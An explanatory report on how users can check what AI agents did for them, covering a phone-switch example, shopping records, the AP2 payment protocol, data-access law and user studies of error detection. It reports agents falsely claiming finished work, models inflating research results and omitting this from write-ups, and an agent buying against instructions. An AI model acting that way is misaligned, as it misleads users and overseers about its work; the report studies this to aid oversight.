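# Which users can independently verify what an AI agent did on their behalf

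## What does it take to check an AI agent's work independently?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions to carry out a user's request. Unlike a chatbot that only writes answers, an agent can also open a website, fill in a form, edit files, send an email or buy something. Many are computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An issue brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reports that Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have all put agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw are also available. Some agents ask the user to allow each action (an approval prompt), while others run a whole job unsupervised. Either way, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the agent, generally leaves the user to check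 the result, which takes more than being careful.

### Who uses agents, and for what

Estimates of how many people use agents vary widely. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults used agentic AI, based on a survey of 7,675 people. A few weeks later, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reported a finding from the fraud-prevention company SEON that 68% of 2,026 US adults used an agent at least once a week for a personal task. Sampling can't explain a gap that size. Many of SEON's respondents probably counted any chatbot as an agent, but even that would not easily explain 68%, because Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that only about four in ten US adults used chatbots to search for information, which was among the most common uses. An EY survey of more than 18,000 people, summarized by the trade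 site TechIntelPro, found that 10% had used agents for purchases and 11% let AI handle shopping refills or banking tasks. For delegation that moves money, a share close to the lower figures seems more believable.

In a study covered by Euronews (2025), 36% of the tasks people gave agents were productivity work, such as editing documents or filtering email, and 21% were learning and research. Shopping, travel and job searches followed. More than half of the requests concerned people's personal lives. People are warier of letting agents spend money. Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card even for a purchase they had requested, and 72% of Americans in a Bank of America survey did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping (Sataua, 2026, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*).

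*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults using 45 scenarios. In their written answers, many favored letting the AI do much of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. That arrangement protects someone only if they can tell a good result from a bad one.

### Checking an action and checking an answer

An agent's closing message is only a report of work done elsewhere, such as in a shop's order system or a bank's ledger, and that work has usually taken effect by the time the user reads about it. With a chatbot, the user can see the whole answer and compare it with another source or ignore it without consequence. An agent's message may be a false completion report, a statement that a task is done when it is not, or not as asked. The agent may also have made a silent error, a mistake that produces no warning and leaves a plausible result.

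An agent can also do exactly what the user wanted and still fail by doing something else the user had not authorized, which chatbots rarely do. For this reason, AppWorld, a test suite that *DelegateEval* (2026) describes, checks the state of the applications afterwards for both completion and unintended changes. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, measured dissatisfaction with unauthorized actions separately from dissatisfaction with poor output.

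Independent verification means checking an agent's work against evidence that the agent did not write. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, safe delegation requires the agent to interpret the request correctly, have permission for each action, and act in an environment that responds as assumed. Someone then has to observe the final state and its side effects. A fluent explanation from the agent doesn't verify any of this, but a transaction receipt or a database field can, because it exists apart from the agent's account. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls the corresponding risk substitution, where the system that acted also generates the explanation and the statement of confidence that justify the action.

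An action trace is the list of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its user. A log is a record of what the agent did, stored by the provider, a merchant, a bank or the user's own device. Which of these records exist, and who may open them, varies widely between tasks. A trace is only partly independent evidence, because the agent wrote the reasons and step descriptions but not the pages shown in the screenshots. A merchant's log is better evidence because the agent didn't write it. Even authentic evidence can mislead, though, since an agent may select the pieces that make a wrong action look successful.

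### A household changes its phone plan

Suppose a household in Britain has three phones on one account, belonging to two adults and their daughter. They pay £72 a month, and their contract has a few months to run. One of the adults tells an agent to move the family to a cheaper plan and keep everyone's number. Twenty minutes later, the agent reports that the switch is complete and that the new price is £54 a month, a saving of £18.

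The example is slightly ahead of current practice. Jackson's *Ofcom* (2026), an article on research by the UK telecoms regulator, reports that 3% of adult internet users had compared telecoms deals with an AI service in the past year. The regulator thinks agents could come to select a deal and prepare it for the user's approval, and might later monitor accounts and carry out switches on their own. Ofcom's *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have* (2026) lists meaningful customer consent among the regulatory difficulties ahead.

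Suppose the new provider allows free cancellation for fourteen days, and the old account closes on day ten. Four things have gone wrong.

| What went wrong | Check that finds it | Where the evidence lies | Last day to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises to £80 a month after six months | Outcome | The price schedule in the new two-year contract | Day 14 |
| Leaving the old contract early costs £90 | Process | A warning page that the agent clicked past | Day 10 |
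| The agent never requested a transfer of the daughter's number | Omissions | The new order, set beside the list of numbers on the old account | Day 10 |
| The old provider offers existing customers the same allowances for £58 a month | Omissions | A page of the old provider's website that the agent never opened | Day 10 |

Over two years the family will pay £1,764 plus the £90 fee, a total of £1,854. Keeping their old plan at £72 a month would have cost £1,728, so the supposedly cheaper plan costs £126 more. The offer the agent missed would have cost £1,392.

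An **outcome check** looks at the result, which here is the contract, the bills and the phones themselves. Its evidence tends to be good because other parties wrote it, but a bad result can easily pass. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which describes software for grading agents, defines a successful outcome as one where a reasonable user who examined the end state would consider the task done. On day one, a reasonable user probably would, since the monthly price is lower and all three phones still ring because the old account is still open. To catch the price rise, the user has to compare the contract with the request term by term. Part of the outcome also hasn't happened yet, because the £90 fee will appear on the old provider's final bill, perhaps on day thirty.

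Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that they check an agent's work well. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyzed posts by OpenClaw users and found that those who called its work useful had either set controls before a run or reviewed the outcome afterward, and that reviewing took them little effort. These users judged success by the outcome, and someone who had missed a silent error would also have reported being satisfied.

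A **process check** looks at the steps and choices that led to the result. In the household's case, it would show that almost a month before the bill arrives, the agent ranked deals by their first month's price and dismissed a page about the exit fee. The quality of the process doesn't always match the outcome. Under the grading scheme in *The Art of Building Verifiers*, an agent gets full process credit if it finds the right product and then hits a login wall, even though the user ends up with nothing. The opposite case is riskier for a household, because a careless run that happens to end well gives false confidence in the next one.

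The main source for checking an agent's work is its trace, which is hard to read. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a verbose list of steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A short summary is easier to read, but *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on evidence for checking web agents after a run, points out that a user can verify a summary only by going back to what the agent did. It adds that a link to the source page may not preserve the page as the agent saw it. For example, a phone tariff offered on Monday may be gone by Thursday.

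An **omissions check** looks for options the agent never showed and steps it never took. These don't appear in the contract or the trace, so the user needs some idea of what should be there. The family can discover that the daughter's number was left out by comparing the old account, which shows three numbers, with the new order, which transfers two. They have no similar list that would reveal the £58 offer, so they would have to repeat the market search they had delegated to the agent.

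Omissions are not always accidental. In *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, the law firm Bristows discusses research by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and asks what happens if an agent puts commercial incentives ahead of the consumer's interests. An agent whose provider earned commission on new contracts would have a reason to leave out an offer to stay with the current supplier. Its trace could still accurately record every deal it did compare.

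### Four conditions

To carry out any of these checks, a person has to get a record, perceive what it contains, understand it, and have time to use it while the error can still be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to hand tasks to AI systems, gives a similar list, in which someone can inspect an outcome directly if they have the capability, tools and authority to evaluate it, and if the outcome is transparent, available and not prohibitively complex. Perception and time should be listed separately, because a user can lack either one while meeting every other condition.

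Imagine three different people in the position of the adult who gave the instruction.

Ruth is blind and uses a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display, one item at a time. The new contract reaches her inbox within the hour. Its price schedule is a picture of a table with no text behind it, so the screen reader announces only a graphic. Ruth knows what an introductory price is and has two free weeks, but she misses the rise to £80 because she can't perceive what the table says.

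Dennis has good eyesight and plenty of time, and he reads every page, but he doesn't understand the terms in the order confirmation. It lists "2 x port-in, 1 x new MSISDN". He sees three lines for three phones and files it away. A port-in is the transfer of an existing number, and MSISDN is the industry's term for a phone number, so the confirmation shows that his daughter is getting a new number.

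Amina drafts commercial contracts, so she would spot the price schedule and the missing transfer in a couple of minutes. But after a run of late shifts, she doesn't open the email until day sixteen. By then her daughter's number is gone and the free cancellation period has ended, so she can complain but can't reverse anything.

None of them can get a record of the £58 offer, because the agent never opened the page and so produced no record of it. Users can also be unable to get a record for more ordinary reasons. For example, if the old account is in a partner's name, only the partner can log in to see which numbers it holds.

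Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. Amina's expertise doesn't help her on day sixteen, and Ruth's two free weeks don't turn a picture into text. If the four conditions were independent, a user who met each one 80% of the time would meet all four only about 41% of the time. In practice they are related, mostly because time can help a user meet the others. Ruth could call the provider and have an employee read the schedule aloud, and Dennis could look up the abbreviation if he suspected that it mattered. These fixes take days, and under the daughter's number there are only ten.

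The household can also make checking easier before the agent starts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends "contract-first decomposition", in which the person delegating divides a task until each part yields a result that an available method can verify. Dennis might ask first for a shortlist with the total cost over two years, then for the order, then for a list of the numbers due to move. He could check each of those and, with no change in his eyesight or education, would catch an error that he missed when the agent reported the whole switch in one message.

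Whether a user can verify an agent's work therefore depends on the task as well as the user. Dennis can easily check a grocery cart that an agent has filled, because he wrote the shopping list, the items and the total fit on one screen, and the shop accepts changes until the evening before delivery. If an agent fills in his tax return, he can read every figure and confirm that the sums add up, but he can't tell whether the agent claimed a relief he isn't entitled to or left out one he is entitled to.

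## What records does an agent leave, and who can see them?

Getting a record is the first of the four conditions for checking an agent's work, and often the one users control least. Even a small purchase leaves records with several companies, each storing only its own part of what happened.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

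### Five records of one shirt

The user's instruction is the only record of what the user wanted. It stays in the chat, where the user can usually reread it, but the shop never receives it. The shop receives an access token, a piece of data showing that an application has permission to use an account. The user may have approved that token weeks earlier, when connecting the agent to the shop, and it can still permit a checkout. As Luitel explains, an instruction not to buy stays inside the provider's systems, so the shop sees a valid token and fills the order.

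The action trace is the most useful record for this user because it should include the moment the agent clicked the order button. A screenshot of the confirmation page would be better evidence than a reason the agent wrote beside it, such as "the user wants this shirt".

The provider's internal log can hold a lot more. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) argues that the companies running agents are well placed to keep logs because they tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. For the shirt order, a full log could include the text the model was processing just before it ordered, perhaps with an instruction someone had hidden in a web page. Users normally see only the part the provider chooses to display.

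The merchant's order lists the item, the price, the time and the account, but it may not show that an agent was involved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. Only seven published stable identifiers that a website could use to recognize them. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. If one of those six bought the shirt, the retailer's log would look as if the user had clicked the button, and the retailer would have good reason to reject the complaint.

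The bank's entry is the least detailed of the five, usually just an amount, a date and a seller's name. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026), a report on a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

| Record | Who holds it | How long | Can the user get it? | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
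| Instruction | Provider, in the chat | Often until the user deletes it | Usually | That the agent obeyed it |
| Visible trace | Provider, with the chat | Usually as long as the chat | Depends on the agent | That the stated reasons were the real ones |
| Internal log | Provider | The provider decides, within the law | Seldom without a formal request | What the shop or bank did next |
| Order | Merchant, with a copy in the user's email | Usually years | The order, but rarely the website's log | What the user had asked for |
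| Payment entry | Bank or card issuer | Usually years | Yes | What the shop sold, or who decided to buy it |

For one shirt, the user could probably join these records by hand. The chat shows the user telling the agent not to buy at 10:02, the trace shows the agent clicking "place order" at 10:09, and the shop's email and the bank's entry match on date and price. Most people would find that convincing. Joining the records is harder when an agent runs several jobs a day, shops on a standing instruction from last month, or shows no trace. In his doctoral research, Luitel followed organizations through years of data breach records, and one history broke into several incomplete ones when identifiers changed or failed to match. He sees the same weakness in agent purchases.

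### Why the agent's summary is weak evidence

The user would probably read the agent's closing message before any of these records. The agent being checked decides what to include in that message, so the message might describe a linen shirt at $27 and leave out the order.

Some false completion reports are blatant. *DecepEval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claims a successful download after its tool reported that the file did not exist. The shirt case is less clear. *MCAIR* (2026) compares what the report claims with what the run achieved. Under that test, the shirt case counts as a false completion report only if whoever judges the run treats the ban on buying as part of the task. Someone who asked only whether the agent had found a suitable shirt would see nothing wrong with the report.

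*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstate their work. The researchers gave twelve models five kinds of file review, such as auditing the code of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The files were short enough for every model to process, and nothing stopped the agents from reading them. The researchers then compared each final report with the transcript of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one line found only in that file.

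In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything 52.8% of the time, ended with a report that didn't disclose the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted the gap 19.6% of the time. Of all 1,140 runs, 988 contained no admission, and the agent had opened every file in 366 of those. A user who assumed that a review was complete whenever the agent admitted no gap would therefore have been right 37% of the time.

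The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. A company's more capable models were no more honest about incomplete work than its less capable ones. Requiring agents to share the job among helper agents increased the number of files read, but reports on reviews that were still incomplete remained mostly misleading.

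These rates shouldn't be applied to shopping. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. An agent looking for one shirt has much less tedious work to skip. But a shopping agent's false claim of completion, like a code reviewer's, can read exactly the same as an honest one.

A summary can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a method of training AI models. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

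Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although those methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so checking them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem because they had the transcripts and the expertise to read them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher but also didn't mention that it had based its method on existing work.

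Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause this. If a grader sees only the agent's report, an agent that admits it finished only part of the work can score lower than one that convincingly claims to have finished. They did not test this idea, but OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3. In response, OpenAI added impossible tasks to its training and rewarded models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

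If the explanation is right, training discourages agents from admitting failure, so users have more reason to believe an admission of failure than a claim of success. The admission also shows them what is left to do. They need another record to support a claim of success.

### What consumer agents let users see and keep

The nearest other record is the trace, and many agents don't offer a full one. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, while six showed only summarized reasoning. Twelve either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they reached a limit. The researchers relied on public documentation and did not test how the agents behaved, so they may have missed undocumented features. Products have also changed since the end of 2025.

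ChatGPT agent leaves a fairly full record. It works in a virtual browser and takes screenshots of the window where the task is running. OpenAI keeps the chats, the agent's browsing history and the screenshots until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 90 days. When the user takes control of the browser, OpenAI does not capture passwords or sensitive data that the user types in. This protects the user's privacy, but the screenshots may be incomplete for a purchase that the user and the agent made together.

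Google also takes screenshots. On its help page, *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Google warns that they become part of any chat the user shares, and that anyone with the link can open the chat. A user can easily show a shop what happened by sending a link, but the screenshots may include an address or other orders. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can change that period. On a work or school account, an administrator controls the settings, and Google says that users may not be able to see how long it keeps their chats.

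The browser's history can also help. Venkat reports in *Chrome's AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"* that Chrome now separates the pages a user opened from those Gemini visited automatically. Someone disputing the shirt purchase could use this history to show that they never opened the checkout page themselves, but it wouldn't show what the agent did there.

Both companies let users download their data. Downloading matters most before a deletion, which OpenAI warns is permanent for chats in Atlas, its browser. Users therefore have to choose between privacy and evidence, since clearing their chats also destroys the only copy of their instructions they can easily reach. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, so the company can hold a record that the user doesn't have.

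Asking for approval before acting matters as much as keeping a record. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT agent required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, so the user in the shirt case would have had a chance to refuse. Once Perplexity's Comet browser had a task, users could not easily step in until it finished. With Comet, a record would only have helped the user complain afterwards.

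People who run an open-source agent on their own computer can keep the complete log themselves, but Chan points out that they also have to set up the logging, and some won't.

### How Google's payment protocol records consent

None of these features gives the shop any evidence of what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to supply it. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported its launch in 2025, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and pay for. According to the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works as follows:

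1. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant sends back a signed copy of the checkout.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, covering what it will buy, and a Payment Mandate, covering the payment. Both contain a code computed from the merchant's checkout. If anyone changes the items or the price, the code no longer matches.
3. A screen called the Trusted Surface shows the user both mandates, and the user approves and signs them. This screen has to run on conventional software with no language model involved.
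4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details. That company checks it and releases a credential for the purchase.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it created, then takes the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

The user can also approve a purchase in advance by signing "open" mandates, which set limits, such as a maximum price, and name the agent allowed to use them. The agent later signs the specific purchase, and the merchant's software checks whether it falls within the limits. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

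AP2 would have stopped the simplest version of the shirt purchase, because a merchant that follows it must have a valid Checkout Mandate before completing an order, and this user never approved one. AP2 doesn't protect the user if the agent goes through the shop's ordinary checkout with a saved card.

The problem is harder when the agent misunderstands the request. AP2's overview says the protocol provides proof of the user's intent, but the agent drafts the mandates from its own interpretation of what the user wants, and the specification doesn't cover how it arrives at that interpretation. Suppose the agent takes the request as permission to buy a shirt once it finds a suitable one, and drafts an open mandate for one shirt at up to $30. The user recognizes the shirt and the price limit, assumes they are search settings, and taps to approve. Every signature is valid, and the user has a harder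 case to argue than if there were no mandate, because there is signed proof that they agreed to the purchase.

A clearly worded approval screen would prevent many such mistakes, but some wishes can't go into a mandate because merchants' software must be able to test each limit automatically. It can test a maximum price, but it would struggle to test whether a shirt is smart enough for a job interview. The documentation for UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. Neither mandate is meant to establish whether the user got what they had in mind.

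The evidence also may not be fully independent, because part of it can come from the company whose agent is in question. AP2 allows one company to fill several or all of the roles, so the agent's provider could also run the screen that records the user's approval. Merchants may accept a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list instead of one made with the user's own credential.

Finally, the user may not have the proof. The specification lists the shopping agent, the merchant and the payment companies as possible sources of mandates and receipts in a dispute. It leaves open how long they must keep these records and how anyone retrieves them. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the user's original words and the approved limits, that every company involved attach the same task number to its records, and that the user receive a receipt in plain language. An investigator could then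 read "do not buy it" next to "one shirt, up to $30" and see the mistake.

### Legal rights to the records

In the United States, the main proposal is the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It is still a bill, so nobody can rely on it yet. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require agents to keep auditable records in real time, follow the user's instructions and avoid self-dealing, and users could not waive these duties.

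The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would have required an agent to give users its records on request, except for any they had told it to delete. Under that clause, the user in the shirt case could have demanded the record of the order. The clause set no minimum period for keeping records. The draft also counted people who run their own agents as providers, so they would have been responsible for supplying their own records.

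Many users would get less from the bill than this suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and use websites as if they were the user, which is how many consumer agents work. The draft covered agents dealing with platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so a purchase from a small clothing shop might fall outside it. Luitel adds that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the provider's records to those of the shop and the payment service. The bill would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to find or develop standards for auditable records, but NIST's project on agent identity starts with agents inside organizations and leaves consumer agents for later. The bill also leaves open who pays for a mistaken purchase.

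People in the European Union already have a broader right. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The first copy is free, and the company normally has a month to respond. UK law gives people a similar right. In the shirt case, the instruction, the order and the payment are personal data, and so are many of the agent's steps in the user's account. The user could request this data from the provider, the shop and the bank, and combine the records.

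Two 2023 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support using the right this way. In one, a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those consultations, which the bank had in its logs, but generally not to the employees' names. In the other, the court held that a dental patient who suspected errors in his treatment could get a free copy of his records without giving a reason. An agent's user is in a similar position to that patient, since they also want the records to check someone else's work. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection.

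The right has practical limits. A month is longer than the 14 days that EU consumers usually have to withdraw from an online purchase, so the user should return the shirt before investigating. The provider can withhold material that would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, which might include parts of its internal log. It also can't hand over data it no longer has, and the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

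The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess credit, but not for an ordinary shopping agent. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can demand these logs, but the Act gives consumers no right to see them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

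The Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. If a bank uses an AI credit score to refuse someone a loan, the applicant can ask what part the system played. But if the applicant's own agent had entered the wrong income on the form, the explanation would cover only the bank's decision. To find out what the agent did, the applicant would need to see the agent's trace or send the agent's provider a GDPR request.

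## Do more skilled users catch more of an agent's mistakes?

A user who has the records still has to understand them. Skilled users ought to be better at this, but "skilled" can mean three things. They may know the subject, as Amina knows contracts. They may be good enough with computers to compare two browser tabs or search a long page easily. Or they may have used agents so often that they expect to know where agents make mistakes. The evidence that skill helps is strongest for subject knowledge, though still thin, and experience with agents doesn't seem to help at all.

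### A coding experiment with hidden errors

The most direct test is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026). It analyzed the work of 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python. Each person did six short tasks, such as adding up the charges on gym members' accounts, with an agent that wrote code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic test and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent error but passed the test.

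The researchers had warned all participants that the automatic test covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, ask the agent questions or edit the file, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result, or 39%. People who rated themselves as beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with agents made no difference.

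The direction of that result is believable, but the percentages are imprecise because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and each encountered at most two silent errors. The beginners' 16.7% represents two fixed errors, and fixing one more would have raised it to about 25%. If skill made no difference, a link this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

Whether people fixed an error also depended heavily on the kind of error. Nine of twelve people fixed the error in the billing task, where the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only one of twelve fixed the error in a scheduling task, where the agent merged two classes if one began when the other ended. That gap is wider than the one between beginners and advanced programmers. Even the advanced group missed more than 40% of the errors it faced.

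### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic test, and the researchers traced how far that checking got.

| How the check ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic test alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
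| The participant produced evidence of the error and misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the error | 28 |

Two-thirds of the failures came before the participant had tested anything specific. A general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, might not expose the billing error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero, but a person has to suspect the refunds before thinking of that test.

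One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, so they tested it themselves. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the unusual cases, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong with its own work. Subject knowledge probably helps users most when they are deciding what might be wrong. The groups are too small to show whether this is why the advanced programmers did better.

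After seeing how their first three solutions performed, participants fixed 51.4% of the silent errors in the second half of the experiment, up from 27.8% in the first. They were no more likely to check, but they targeted their checks better and read the results more accurately. Some of the gain may come from practice. Ordinary users seldom get this kind of feedback, because nobody tells them that an agent's booking contained an error they missed.

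A recent visible failure may also have made people more alert, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came right after a task that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It fits what one regular AI user told them in an earlier round of interviews: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

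Careful checking was hard to recognize from the outside. People who fixed an error took longer on the task than those who missed one and spent more of that time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two groups. A provider that counted clicks to measure users' attention could easily misjudge it.

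### Feeling sure is a poor guide

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the final code met every requirement. In 79% of cases where they had missed a silent error, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. Seeing their mistakes from the first half barely reduced their confidence. Less experienced programmers succeeded less often but were no less confident.

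Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better than asking how sure they were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they fixed. These ratings didn't help in comparing one person with another, but a user may learn more by asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than by asking "Am I sure?"

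Confidence was just as uninformative in a larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, judged whether AI-written assertions were right. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as random guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 either way.

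Ninety percent of the people who saw one incorrect assertion mistook it for a correct one. The assertion was meant to check a function that returns the items two lists have in common. It looked sensible, but it rejected some correct results when an item appeared twice in the first list.

Kaufman and Murali also found no sign that programming experience, Python expertise or use of AI models predicted accuracy. This seriously challenges the skill difference in *Looks Fine to Me*, since the sample was more than twice as large. But Kaufman and Murali's 86 programmers mostly had to judge a line of code by reading it in an online survey, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues gave people a place to run the code and try to break it. Skill may help more when people can run the code. The difference in the smaller experiment may also have been partly luck.

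Adding a plain-language explanation didn't make the programmers more accurate overall. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, they judged less accurately than with a complete explanation and felt more confident than with no explanation. An agent's closing message is often an incomplete explanation of this kind.

*Looks Fine to Me* and the assertion study both concern code, but experts in other fields also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could find errors planted in an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught fewer errors when the AI had failed to report something (40%) than when it had reported something that wasn't there (51%), which fits the general difficulty of noticing omissions. They changed their own rating in only 21% of the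 cases with a planted error, compared with 17% for correct output, so some seem to have noticed a problem without changing their rating.

### A pizza, some tuna recipes and an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) reports three Microsoft studies with tasks closer to what a household might ask of an agent. Each study had twelve participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. If computer skills and familiarity with agents were enough to catch an agent's mistakes, these participants should have done well.

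In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once on Magentic-UI, a browser agent that displays its plan, steps and screenshots. They could change the plan or take over the browser. The researchers then checked what each person and the agent had achieved together, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Wrong results | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed an item that wasn't in the cart |
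| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a ticket price it couldn't find |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged three items in the cart, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have spotted the error by looking at the cart, which takes no special knowledge.

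The aquarium task was harder to check because a wrong total looked just like a right one, even to someone who checked every sum. It involved two adults and two children, aged five and two, visiting four times in a year. In six attempts the agent estimated the youth price. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

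Some users accepted errors even though they had noticed a problem. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five would probably do, which is reasonable when planning dinner. Another noticed during the aquarium task that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted the answer anyway.

### Better displays, same missed errors

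Participants had complained that the list of steps was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter designs. In the second study, twelve employees, eight of whom had also been in the first, judged finished tasks in which some of the agent's answers were wrong.

| Design | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
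| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design was tested on its own three tasks, so the differences between designs may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart contributed to this because it showed a sensible plan but not how badly the agent had carried out one of the steps. The list of assumptions showed what the agent had taken for granted, and some participants used it to find errors.

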